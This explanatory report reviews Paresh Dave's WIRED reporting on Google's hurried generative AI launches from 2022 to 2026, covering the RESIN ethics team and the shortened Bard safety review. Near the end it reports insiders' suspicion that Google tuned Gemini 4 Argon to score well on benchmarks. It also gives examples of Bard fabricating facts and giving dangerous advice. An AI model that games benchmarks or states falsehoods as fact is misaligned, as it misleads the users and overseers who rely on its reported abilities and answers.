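# Paresh Dave's WIRED Reporting on Google's Generative AI Products

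## Who Paresh Dave is and what he reported about Google

Paresh Dave is a senior writer at WIRED, an American technology magazine. His best-known reporting on Google covers the period after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google hurried to respond with its own generative AI products, which produce text or images on request. Dave and a co-author found that Google gave a team 100 days to build a rival chatbot and shortened the safety review before its release. Dave also reported that in January 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which reviewed projects against the company's published rules for AI. Some employees thought Google was launching products faster than it could review them, while executives defended the speed.

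### From Los Angeles to the Google beat

Dave grew up in San Diego and graduated from the University of Southern California. According to *Paresh Dave*, a Los Angeles Times staff profile, he was a technology reporter at the paper from May 2013 to September 2017, mostly covering local tech companies, digital media and video games, and had earlier covered the criminal courts and the business of sports. Reuters then hired him to cover Google, YouTube and the self-driving car company Waymo, Talking Biz News reported. He moved to WIRED in January 2023, as Roush announced in *Wired hires Dave as a senior writer covering big tech* (2023), a month before Google presented its first answer to ChatGPT. *Paresh Dave*, a professional profile on The Org, describes his beat at the magazine as the inner workings of big tech companies.

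The closest forerunner of Dave's WIRED articles is *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, a story he wrote with Jeffrey Dastin for Reuters, published on December 23, 2020. They reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on research papers. Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said they believed the company was starting to interfere with studies of possible harms. Google declined to comment.

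Much of that story rests on documents. The reporters saw internal webpages explaining the policy and a draft of a paper on recommender systems, the software that picks what users of services like YouTube see next. The draft raised concerns about disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead credits such systems with promoting "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content." Readers can compare the two texts without trusting anyone's memory. The reason for each change is harder to know, because the manager who told the authors to "strike a positive tone" also said this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Dave and Dastin reported both parts of the message.

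### The two main articles and their evidence

In January 2024, WIRED published *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which Dave wrote alone, about the breakup of Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN. The team applied the AI Principles, the rules for developing and using AI that Google introduced in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, a Google company profile, credits Gennai with founding the team that year. Four unnamed people told Dave that Gennai had left the role of director and that the team had been split up. A Google spokesperson told him the work would continue.

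The accounts of four insiders, and a reply from Google that did not deny the move, are good evidence that Google reorganized the team. They are much weaker evidence that reviews would become less strict, because the change was only days old and nobody had yet seen how the new arrangement worked. Four people also cannot show how many of their colleagues shared their worry. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge whether any of them lost influence in the reshuffle and resented it. Later retellings add little. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) repeats WIRED's headline almost word for word, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* cites no firsthand source of its own.

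The second article, *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI*, appeared in March 2025 and draws on far more sources. Dave wrote it with Arielle Pardes, a former WIRED senior writer who had covered Silicon Valley for the magazine for five and a half years, according to Talking Biz News. They interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees, including a dozen top executives who spoke on the record. One was Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who ran the chatbot project. Hsiao compared the work to "sprinting a marathon" and said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast," according to Quartz's account of the article.

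With 50 interviews, reporters can check accounts against one another and establish dates, deadlines and the order of decisions with some confidence. Executives who speak under their own names can also be held to what they said. But the reporters chose whom to approach, and those people chose whether to talk, so the interviews don't show what share of Google's staff thought the launches were reckless. Hindsight could also affect the accounts. By March 2025, Google's models ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, which gave executives good reason to tell the story as a comeback. A former employee who had left unhappy might tell it less favorably.

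In an on-the-record interview, Hsiao, the executive in charge, described an error in an early advertisement as "an innocent mistake." The interview shows how Hsiao explains the error, but no interview can show whether a longer launch review, the checks a product goes through before release, would have caught it.

### Other articles, and who wrote what

Dave has confirmed bylines on at least two other stories about Google and AI. In May 2022, while he was at Reuters, iTnews published his story about a dispute inside Google over research on using AI to design computer chips. On February 4, 2025, WIRED published *Google Lifts a Ban on Using Its AI for Weapons and Surveillance*, by Dave and Caroline Haskins. Google had removed a set of 2018 commitments from its AI Principles that day, including promises not to develop weapons or surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

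On February 19, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch cited the second of these stories in a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to explain the change (Senator Markey's office, 2025). The letter cites Dave and Haskins for the concerns of current and former employees, and two reporters at The Washington Post, which also covered the change, for the removal itself.

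Dave's colleagues wrote much of WIRED's best-known coverage of the same products. Will Knight reported the announcement of Google's chatbot, and Lauren Goode interviewed Liz Reid, the head of Google's search business. Reece Rogers wrote about the company's admission that its AI search summaries had gone wrong. Dave reported mainly on how Google made its decisions and what people inside the company thought of them.

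### Language models and the threat to search

Chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Given the words so far, the model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process does not check the answer against the facts. The likely continuation is often true because much of the training text is accurate. When it isn't, the result can be a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact in the same fluent tone as the rest of the answer.

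This was awkward for a company whose main product helps people find information. In July 2023 Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google's British business, told the BBC that the company's chatbot was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information." Fortune (2023) reported the interview and also quoted an earlier remark by Pichai that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem."

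Google presented LaMDA, a capable language model built for conversation, in 2021, well before ChatGPT, but gave the public only limited access. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT came out, told Fortune (2023) that such systems first impress and then disappoint "in a thousand little ways." After ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, answered that LaMDA had similar abilities, but that the company had decided to wait because releasing a chatbot that might spread false information was risky.

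The decision fit a pattern at Google of holding back AI products. In October 2020, an ethics committee of about 20 people at Google's cloud business voted unanimously against building a system to judge borrowers' creditworthiness, because a model trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The cloud unit thought the market for such a system could be worth billions of dollars a year. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes the vote and another 2020 decision, in which a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

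ChatGPT created a risk that Google would lose advertising revenue by waiting. Google's search engine answers a question with a page of links and earns money from the advertisements around them. A chatbot gives the answer directly, so a satisfied user has less reason to look at the links or advertisements. The feared collapse in search revenue, which was still growing by 15 percent, had not come by the third quarter of 2025. Search brought in $56.56 billion that quarter, more than half of Google's roughly $100 billion in revenue, according to Big Technology.

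### The launches, December 2022 to May 2024

In December 2022 news outlets reported that Pichai had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, though he later denied issuing one. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their executive posts in 2019, came back for emergency meetings. That month Hsiao took on the job of building a competitor in 100 days. In January 2023, while that work was under way, Google announced that it would lay off 12,000 people.

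Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft showed a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google first gave access to a small group of outside testers, and Pichai asked employees across the company to spend two to four hours each trying Bard.

On March 21, Google began opening Bard to the public in the United States and Britain through a waitlist. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment." A notice under the text box warned that Bard might give inaccurate or offensive answers. The release came 100 days after December 11, 2022, so the team met its deadline or came very close.

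In April 2023, Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and the London laboratory DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind. According to the commentator Bouchard, the two had worked separately for almost a decade after Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. In May 2023, Google moved Bard from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, and opened it to 180 countries.

The merged unit's main product was Gemini, a family of models that Google unveiled on December 6, 2023. Google also gave the name Gemini to its Bard chatbot on February 8, 2024. Quartz, in its summary of the WIRED feature, confuses the two events and dates the renamed chatbot to December. Between the two dates, the chatbot was still called Bard, though it now ran on a Gemini model. Google split up RESIN during the same period.

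Also in February 2024, the Gemini chatbot's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people and restored it in August. On May 14, 2024, Google released AI Overviews across the United States, placing AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results. Some summaries advised people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza.

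Even so, Google counted 900 million regular users of its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

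## The employees' case: launches outran safety review

Employees who objected to the pace of Google's launches argued that its reviewers could find risks in a product but often had no power to stop it. Most product teams did not have to consult the reviewers, and executives could overrule them. This mattered less while executives were reluctant to release a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, executives wanted products released within months, and some employees feared that development would become too rushed to be safe.

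### How RESIN worked

Teams from across Google could submit projects to RESIN, whose staff compared them with the AI Principles, gave feedback and sometimes blocked them. Dave reported in January 2024 that RESIN had stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms because people could use them to make deepfakes. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of Bard. RESIN's work led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less inclined to treat the chatbot as human. The number of reviews comes from Google's annual report and does not show how many of them changed a product.

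Google required a privacy review for every project, but it let most teams decide whether to ask for guidance on the AI Principles. The exceptions were research papers and the cloud business's products and customer deals. Two employees had already told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). Gennai, the team's founder, argued at a Google conference in 2022 that responsible AI work improves products by reducing unfair bias. That is a reason to volunteer for a review, but a team with a deadline also has a reason to skip it, because a review takes time and may produce a written objection.

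In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, published after Gemini's image generator failed in 2024, an anonymous former employee described the daily routine more harshly. Staff submitted cases through an online form, and colleagues assigned them to reviewers under a system known as CHAOS. The form sent no alerts, and reviews had no deadline unless someone noted that a launch was near, so a request could sit untouched while the reviewer was away. The former employee said many reviewers had no technical background. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team answered to different managers and could refuse.

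Google replied that these "old claims" came from one former employee and inaccurately described how it launches AI products. The details about the form and the reviewers' training come only from that employee, who was plainly angry with the company. The claim that teams could refuse is easier to believe because it fits what Dave and Bloomberg reported about voluntary reviews.

In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance unit of its global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Google said the move would centralize AI governance across its products, but some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. Fox Business's source said this happened, with risk assessments shifting from how a model might affect users to what business risk it posed to Google.

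### The review of Bard

After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and head of global affairs, met with the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful group of research and safety executives. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in April 2023, describes the meeting based on a recording of Gennai recounting it to her staff. In Gennai's retelling, Walker called the releases "the company priority" and said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in January 2023 that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms.

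Gennai brought the same message to RESIN, the review team she directed, in December 2022. She told her staff to expect a lower standard and linked it to the pace of releases. Google scored products for release readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch and that the score might not need to reach 99. Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is unclear how much worse a product at 80 percent would be than one at 99.

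RESIN had by then documented several dangers of chatbots, including that they could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. When Google asked employees to test Bard, their reports confirmed the first of these dangers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar." Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third received scuba diving advice that could have caused serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. The bad answers show that Google's managers had ample warning before the release in March, though they do not alone prove that Google was reckless, since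 companies run such tests to find faults.

Dave and Pardes reported in their 2025 feature that Google shortened its usual review for Bard and that, according to people involved, it overruled reviewers on some of the problems they flagged. In March 2023, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. The New York Times reported that April, citing two people familiar with the process, that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed that recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported the same month that Gennai overruled an evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

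In response, Gennai told The New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks that the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that Google could go ahead with a limited experimental launch if it came with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

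Bloomberg drew on 18 current and former Google workers, and The New York Times on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Some people may have spoken to both, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. Gennai's replies are better evidence, because she accepted that her staff had written an evaluation, that she had changed it, and that senior leaders approved the launch afterwards. The two sides still dispute whether her changes weakened the document. She could have lengthened the list of risks but softened the wording about how serious they were, in which case both sides described the edit correctly. Only comparing the two versions would settle this.

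### Whether Google's denial can also be true

In reply to the 2025 feature, Google said that no team with a role in "green-lighting or blocking a launch" had advised against launching. This seems to contradict the account of two reviewers who recommended against launching, but both could be true. Gennai had told The New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. If she was right, RESIN had no role in approving or blocking Bard, so Google's statement does not cover RESIN's reviewers.

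Google's statement also refers to teams rather than individuals. After Gennai removed the recommendation, RESIN as a team had not advised against the launch, even though two of its members had. On either reading of the statement, Google and the reviewers can both be telling the truth.

If they are, Google's denial supports much of the employees' argument. RESIN had been able to block other products. According to Gennai, it had no vote on Bard because Google had decided to call Bard an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of products with that label. Inside the company, the label also took the decision about release away from the people who had studied the risks.

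The silence of the teams that did have a say is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the Advanced Technology Review Council was one of them, Walker had told its members that the releases were a company priority before anyone asked them about Bard. Walker also ran the division that included RESIN. Bloomberg's sources said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them, and that some of these employees had come to think it futile to speak up. Google had also tightened the rules for internal mailing lists, which several employees saw as a way of policing speech. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, described the difficult position of people who were "literally hired to say" that a product was not ready for the public, but who slowed down their colleagues whenever they said it.

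None of this proves that Google should have held Bard back. Senior leaders have to weigh benefits as well as risks, and a company can reasonably give them the last word. Google limited the first release to some users and said it did so because of the internal debates. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. When The New York Times asked about the dispute, Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the company released AI responsibly through its AI Principles and "internal governance structures". But the team in charge of those principles had no power to block Bard's release and could only describe the dangers.

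### The breakup of RESIN

In January 2024, Gennai left the post of director, and Sara Tangdall, RESIN's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, moved to the software company Salesforce. Gabriel told Dave that Google had transferred 90 percent of RESIN's staff to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, and that the other 10 percent would stay in place. Dave's sources knew of no layoffs.

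Gabriel said the change put the team at the center of trust and safety work that was already "baked into our product reviews and plans." This is a serious answer to the problem of voluntary review, because a product team cannot easily avoid people who take part in its ordinary checks. But Gabriel would not say how Google would handle future reviews under the AI Principles, and some of Dave's sources said nobody had told them either. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the former RESIN staff had gained influence over launches or had taken on other work.

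WIRED's 2024 article puts the team at about 30 people, and its 2025 article puts it at about a dozen. The dozen cannot be the people who stayed behind after the split, since 10 percent of 30 is three. It may count only those who reviewed products before launch, or the team at an earlier date. The workload was heavy at either size, since 500 reviews a year comes to about 17 each for 30 people, or more than 40 each for 12. But hundreds of other employees also worked on AI oversight, so RESIN's size is a poor measure of Google's total effort.

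Before the split, Google had already assigned the ethical review of its most advanced models, the Gemini models, to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, according to a December 2023 technical paper that Dave cited. Reviewers inside the laboratory can see a model while its developers can still change it, but they also belong to the organization whose work they judge. Because the council was responsible for reviewing the Gemini models, the breakup of RESIN could not by itself have weakened that review. It could have affected the products that Google built with the models, since RESIN's remit covered all of the company's core services.

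Pichai gave Google's reasons more fully in *Building for our AI future* in April 2024, writing that the company was putting more money into AI testing within trust and safety, and that the changes created clearer responsibility and accountability. Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Other experienced people left the company, including its privacy and compliance chiefs, whose work was to keep Google within its rules. Their departures alone do not show that they had lost an argument over AI.

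### Limits on publishing research

Google also restricted researchers' ability to warn the public about the technology behind its products. Late in 2020 it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper that warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. According to The New York Times, Google then pushed out Gebru after she criticized its diversity efforts, and Mitchell after accusing her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the two researchers' removal was a turning point. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work," and that doing such work had counted against the employee in a performance review.

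It is less clear how Google treated El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher and university professor. El Mhamdi used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest AI models are more vulnerable to attack and carry unusual privacy risks. According to The New York Times, Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a critical paper and asked for substantial changes, so he released it through the École Polytechnique in France. Bloomberg describes a milder exchange over a paper it dates to late 2022, in which Google questioned his participation under its name and he volunteered to drop the affiliation. The accounts may concern different papers, but both describe research that warned about the kind of model Google was preparing to sell and that was published without Google's name. El Mhamdi resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons.

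### The 2026 move into global affairs

The dispute over where reviewers should sit returned in August 2026, when Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that had housed RESIN. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the story after the newspaper reviewed an internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026).

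Some members told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to ask the right questions and detect threats. Google rejected several members' requests to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report. Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

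The transfer was part of a wider reorganization, which DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates to early September. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, had just taken charge of Google DeepMind, and his predecessor wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini models were "in good hands." Blueprint for Free Speech noted that Google was also integrating the laboratory more closely with the rest of the company. The responsibility team may therefore have moved as part of this integration, and not because anyone wanted weaker safety tests.

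The staff's objection in 2026 closely resembles Google's own reasoning in 2024, when Pichai sent responsibility teams to Google DeepMind so that they would be near the people building the models. In 2026 Google moved a responsibility team away from those people so that it would be near other responsibility teams. Both arrangements have their uses, but a team that tests a model for weapons risks depends heavily on early access to it. The members' fears were predictions made before the move. How soon the team now receives new models and how often developers act on its findings would help show whether those fears were justified.

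## Google's case: caution had become too costly

In defense of launching AI products faster, Google's executives argued that the company had lost its lead and some of its best researchers by waiting. They also said that Google had tested Bard widely, that no amount of testing could find every error, and that the results had justified the change. These arguments make a good case that Google had to release a chatbot, but a weaker one that it had to shorten its safety review to do so.

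### The cost of waiting

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the work that became LaMDA as a side project. Noam Shazeer joined him later, having helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the two men pressed Google to open the chatbot to outside researchers, build it into the Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company. Shazeer later said they had expected to "have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

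Dave and Pardes's 2025 feature reported a broader complaint that thousands of people at Google could veto a product but nobody could approve one. In such a system, a reviewer risks blame for a harmful launch, but nobody is blamed when a useful product never appears. In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, stressed what the public stood to gain, citing flood alerts covering 350 million people and AlphaFold, a Google system that helps biologists study proteins. Neither is a chatbot, though, and Google developed both under its earlier, slower approach.

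The same executives had defended that approach only months before. At the staff meeting after ChatGPT's release, Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup," according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*. Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* that Manyika also urged care that month. Google later told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that because of the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

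Google's leaders still disagree about whether the caution was a mistake. In a December 2025 Stanford talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Brin said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things." Pichai had been more forgiving two months earlier, saying in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared and that releasing it then would have been risky. He added that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

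If Pichai is right, Google was deciding in late 2022 whether to launch its chatbot soon or somewhat later, not whether to launch it at all. Its executives also did not talk as if a few months would decide the contest. In February 2023, Pichai reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. In a leaked recording, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, called the moment "the very first minute of a new game."

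Losing researchers hurts Google, but releasing products faster did not reliably prevent it. Noam Shazeer had returned to Google and was one of three people leading work on the Gemini models when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in early 2025 for *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. By August 2026 he had left again, this time for OpenAI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic and that Jeff Dean was leaving to start a company. Google was releasing products quickly by then, so its old caution cannot explain these departures.

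### What 80,000 testers could find

On the day Bard opened to the public, Pichai told employees that about 80,000 of them had helped test it. Google had also invited 10,000 "trusted testers from a variety of backgrounds," according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). If all 80,000 employees gave the two to four hours Pichai had requested, they spent 160,000 to 320,000 hours on Bard, but it was still labeled an experiment.

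The number of testers measures how widely Google looked for faults, not how it responded to them. Employees had found that the chatbot gave dangerous advice and urged the company not to launch it, but they had no vote on the decision. Most tested it for a few hours alongside their regular jobs. A specialist in fraud or self-harm might find more faults in a week than thousands of colleagues asking everyday questions.

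Another gap appeared on Bard's first day in public, when Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked it which side it took in the US government's antitrust lawsuit against Google. Bard answered that it sided with the government and hoped the court would break up the company's monopoly. Google told Prakash that Bard should not endorse one viewpoint on subjective topics. The answer was harmless, but it was an obvious question for a Google employee to ask. Either the testers missed it or Google launched without fixing the problem.

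Google did not test every product as thoroughly as Bard, so the size of the Bard test is a poor guide to how it checked later products. Early prototypes of both Bard and Gemini's image generator produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's summary of the WIRED feature. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Brin blamed the image generator's public failure in 2024 mostly on "not thorough testing."

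### Releasing a product and correcting it

Hsiao and Pandu Nayak, a scientist who works on Google's search engine, argued in the 2025 feature that testing cannot remove every error, so a company must release a product, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. Pichai had told employees in his launch memo that users would "surprise us" and that "things will go wrong." Manyika told Marketplace that Google would "course correct as we go" because it was learning from users.

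A simple calculation supports Google's case. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million questions. Testers who ask 100,000 questions have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If the public then asks ten million questions a day, the chatbot will give that answer about ten times a day. Only a much larger test or a release would be likely to reveal the fault.

The calculation weakens Google's case when the fault is common. If one answer in a hundred is bad, testers who ask 500 questions will almost certainly see one. The argument can excuse a company for missing a rare fault, but not for releasing a product with serious faults that its testers have already reported. It also doesn't explain why Google changed course, because testing was just as incomplete when the company was holding LaMDA back.

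Another problem with correcting errors after release is that some users receive wrong answers before anyone fixes them. By May 2026, a New York Times analysis had found that Google's AI-generated search answers were correct 90 percent of the time, a figure Google disputed as too low. By then, users could not turn the answers off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unlike people who joined the waitlist for Bard, people who searched on Google had not chosen to try an experiment.

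Executives summed up their approach as "bold and responsible," a phrase that grew out of discussions among Manyika, Pichai, Dean and others. The reporter Gerrit De Vynck noted that critics saw a contradiction in it, and Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher, asked, "What does it mean honestly?" Manyika answered such critics by saying that half the world thought Google was moving too slowly and the other half too fast, which he called a healthy tension. But criticism from both sides does not show that the pace is right, because Google could be moving too slowly on useful tools and too fast on risky ones.

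### The results in the 2025 feature

Dave and Pardes reported several signs that the faster approach had worked. One was that Gemini beat its OpenAI rival on 30 of 32 standard tests, or benchmarks, when Google unveiled it in December 2023. Benchmarks measure how many set problems a model solves in fields such as mathematics and coding, but not how well a company checked a product before launch. Two months later, the launch of Gemini's image generator failed badly.

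The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also nearly doubled from its low. A share price reflects what investors expect the whole company to earn, including from advertising and cloud computing, and it can move for reasons that have little to do with product reviews. In late 2025, Alphabet gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in about six weeks. Fortune (2025) linked the rise to an investment by Warren Buffett, demand for Google's AI chips and general enthusiasm for its AI work.

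A third success was NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into summaries, including audio ones that sound like a podcast. Kantrowitz (2025) noted in *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* that it had a rating of 4.8 from more than 13,000 reviews in Apple's App Store. This is good evidence that people who chose to use and rate NotebookLM liked it. The tool is less prone to error than an open-ended chatbot because it works from the documents it is given. Dean told Patel that a model's view of such text is "really sharp and clear," whereas what it has learned in training is "all a bit squishy." NotebookLM may therefore have succeeded more because its design was safer than because Google launched it faster.

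The WIRED article also reported a 90 percent approval rate for Google's AI weather summaries. This figure covers only users who responded, and they may differ from those who didn't. Users can also like a clear summary without knowing whether the forecast is accurate.

Other outlets emphasized different parts of the feature. Quartz presented it mainly as a comeback story, citing the 100-day deadline, Hsiao's remarks and Google's plan to invest $75 billion in 2025, and left out the reviewers' objections. Android Authority led with the racial stereotypes. WIRED clarified a quotation from Nayak on the day it published the feature, so the amended version is the one to quote.

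### Other explanations for the recovery

Google changed much more than its reviews after ChatGPT. Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the most important change by far was Google DeepMind's central role. The merged lab built the core models, and other divisions put them into products such as search and Gmail. A Google employee told him that hundreds of engineers had moved from search to the lab. Someone at a rival company said Google made decisions faster once Pichai gave the lab real authority.

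Google also had computing power that most competitors lacked. It trained its models on its own chips, so it avoided the shortages that other companies faced when buying from Nvidia. According to Brin, Google had started developing those chips about 12 years earlier, long before Bard's hurried review. Dean told Patel that better algorithms contribute at least as much as hardware and scale to the improvements from one generation of models to the next.

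None of this would have helped Google if it had kept its models private, as it did with LaMDA. Fewer reviews also led to faster launches, according to one employee. Liz Reid, the head of search, simplified a review process that had become slow and repetitive. "Lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore," the employee told Kantrowitz. "And things shipped." Reid's team then put AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, one click away from ordinary results.

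Kantrowitz argues that Google made fewer embarrassing mistakes even as it became faster. He wrote that by November 2025 the company had gone all year without an error like its advice to eat rocks. This is the best evidence for the executives' position, because it suggests that Google could drop reviews without causing more public failures. But better models make fewer glaring errors regardless of how a company reviews them, and counting embarrassments leaves out mistakes that nobody publicizes. The employee also did not say whether the lost reviews were safety checks or duplicate approvals.

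People inside Google attributed the lack of new embarrassments to Pichai's reaction to the failures of 2024, one of which he called "completely unacceptable" in a memo. If they are right, it helped that staff had become more careful, which is close to what the reviewers had wanted.

### Google's standing in 2026

In May 2026, Google said its Gemini chatbot had 900 million regular users, matching OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. By August, Google reported more than 950 million users a month. Its advertising revenue also rose 16 percent to $77 billion in the last quarter before the May announcement.

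These numbers partly measure how easily people come across Gemini. Google includes it on Android phones and in services such as Gmail and Maps, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to use it in a future version of Siri. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told The New York Times that success depended on "where it is" as well as on how good the model was. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) lists scale, distribution and cash flow as Google's advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google had all three before it released Bard.

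Google had more trouble with the models themselves that year. In August, Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had led the merged laboratory since 2023, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had by then missed its June launch target, and quick reviews help little when a model isn't ready. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news of Hassabis's move.

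Google returned to the AI race at the end of September with Gemini 4 Argon, which it released only to its own staff and selected cybersecurity partners. In Google's tests, Argon did well at coding and office tasks, where the company had been struggling. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some employees found Argon disappointing in real use. Two insiders suspected that Google had tuned it to score well on benchmarks. Google denied that it underperformed at coding.

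## What three public failures show about the dispute

Google employees who objected to the pace of its launches and executives who defended it disagree about whether a slower or stronger review would have prevented the company's public failures. The answer differs by case. One person checking Bard's sentence about the telescope could have caught the error. Testers asked Google to block the type of picture that later embarrassed it. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the AI Overviews advice about eating rocks, but Google could have limited the damage by showing the summaries on fewer searches.

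### Bard's telescope error

Google's February 2023 advertisement for Bard showed a user asking which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope "took the very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, as Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* (2024) recounts. But astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004.

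The error probably came from a misreading of a NASA post. In September 2022 NASA announced that, for the first time, astronomers had used Webb to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had already taken such images. A language model that predicts likely words can easily turn NASA's statement into the claim that Webb took the first one ever, because the two sentences are almost the same. This is a guess, since Bard's answer did not show which text it came from.

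Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error became news. Some reports say the shares fell 8 percent and others say 9, probably because some used the day's low and others the closing price. The error may not have caused the whole loss. Microsoft had shown its new version of Bing the day before, and investors were already asking whether Google had fallen behind.

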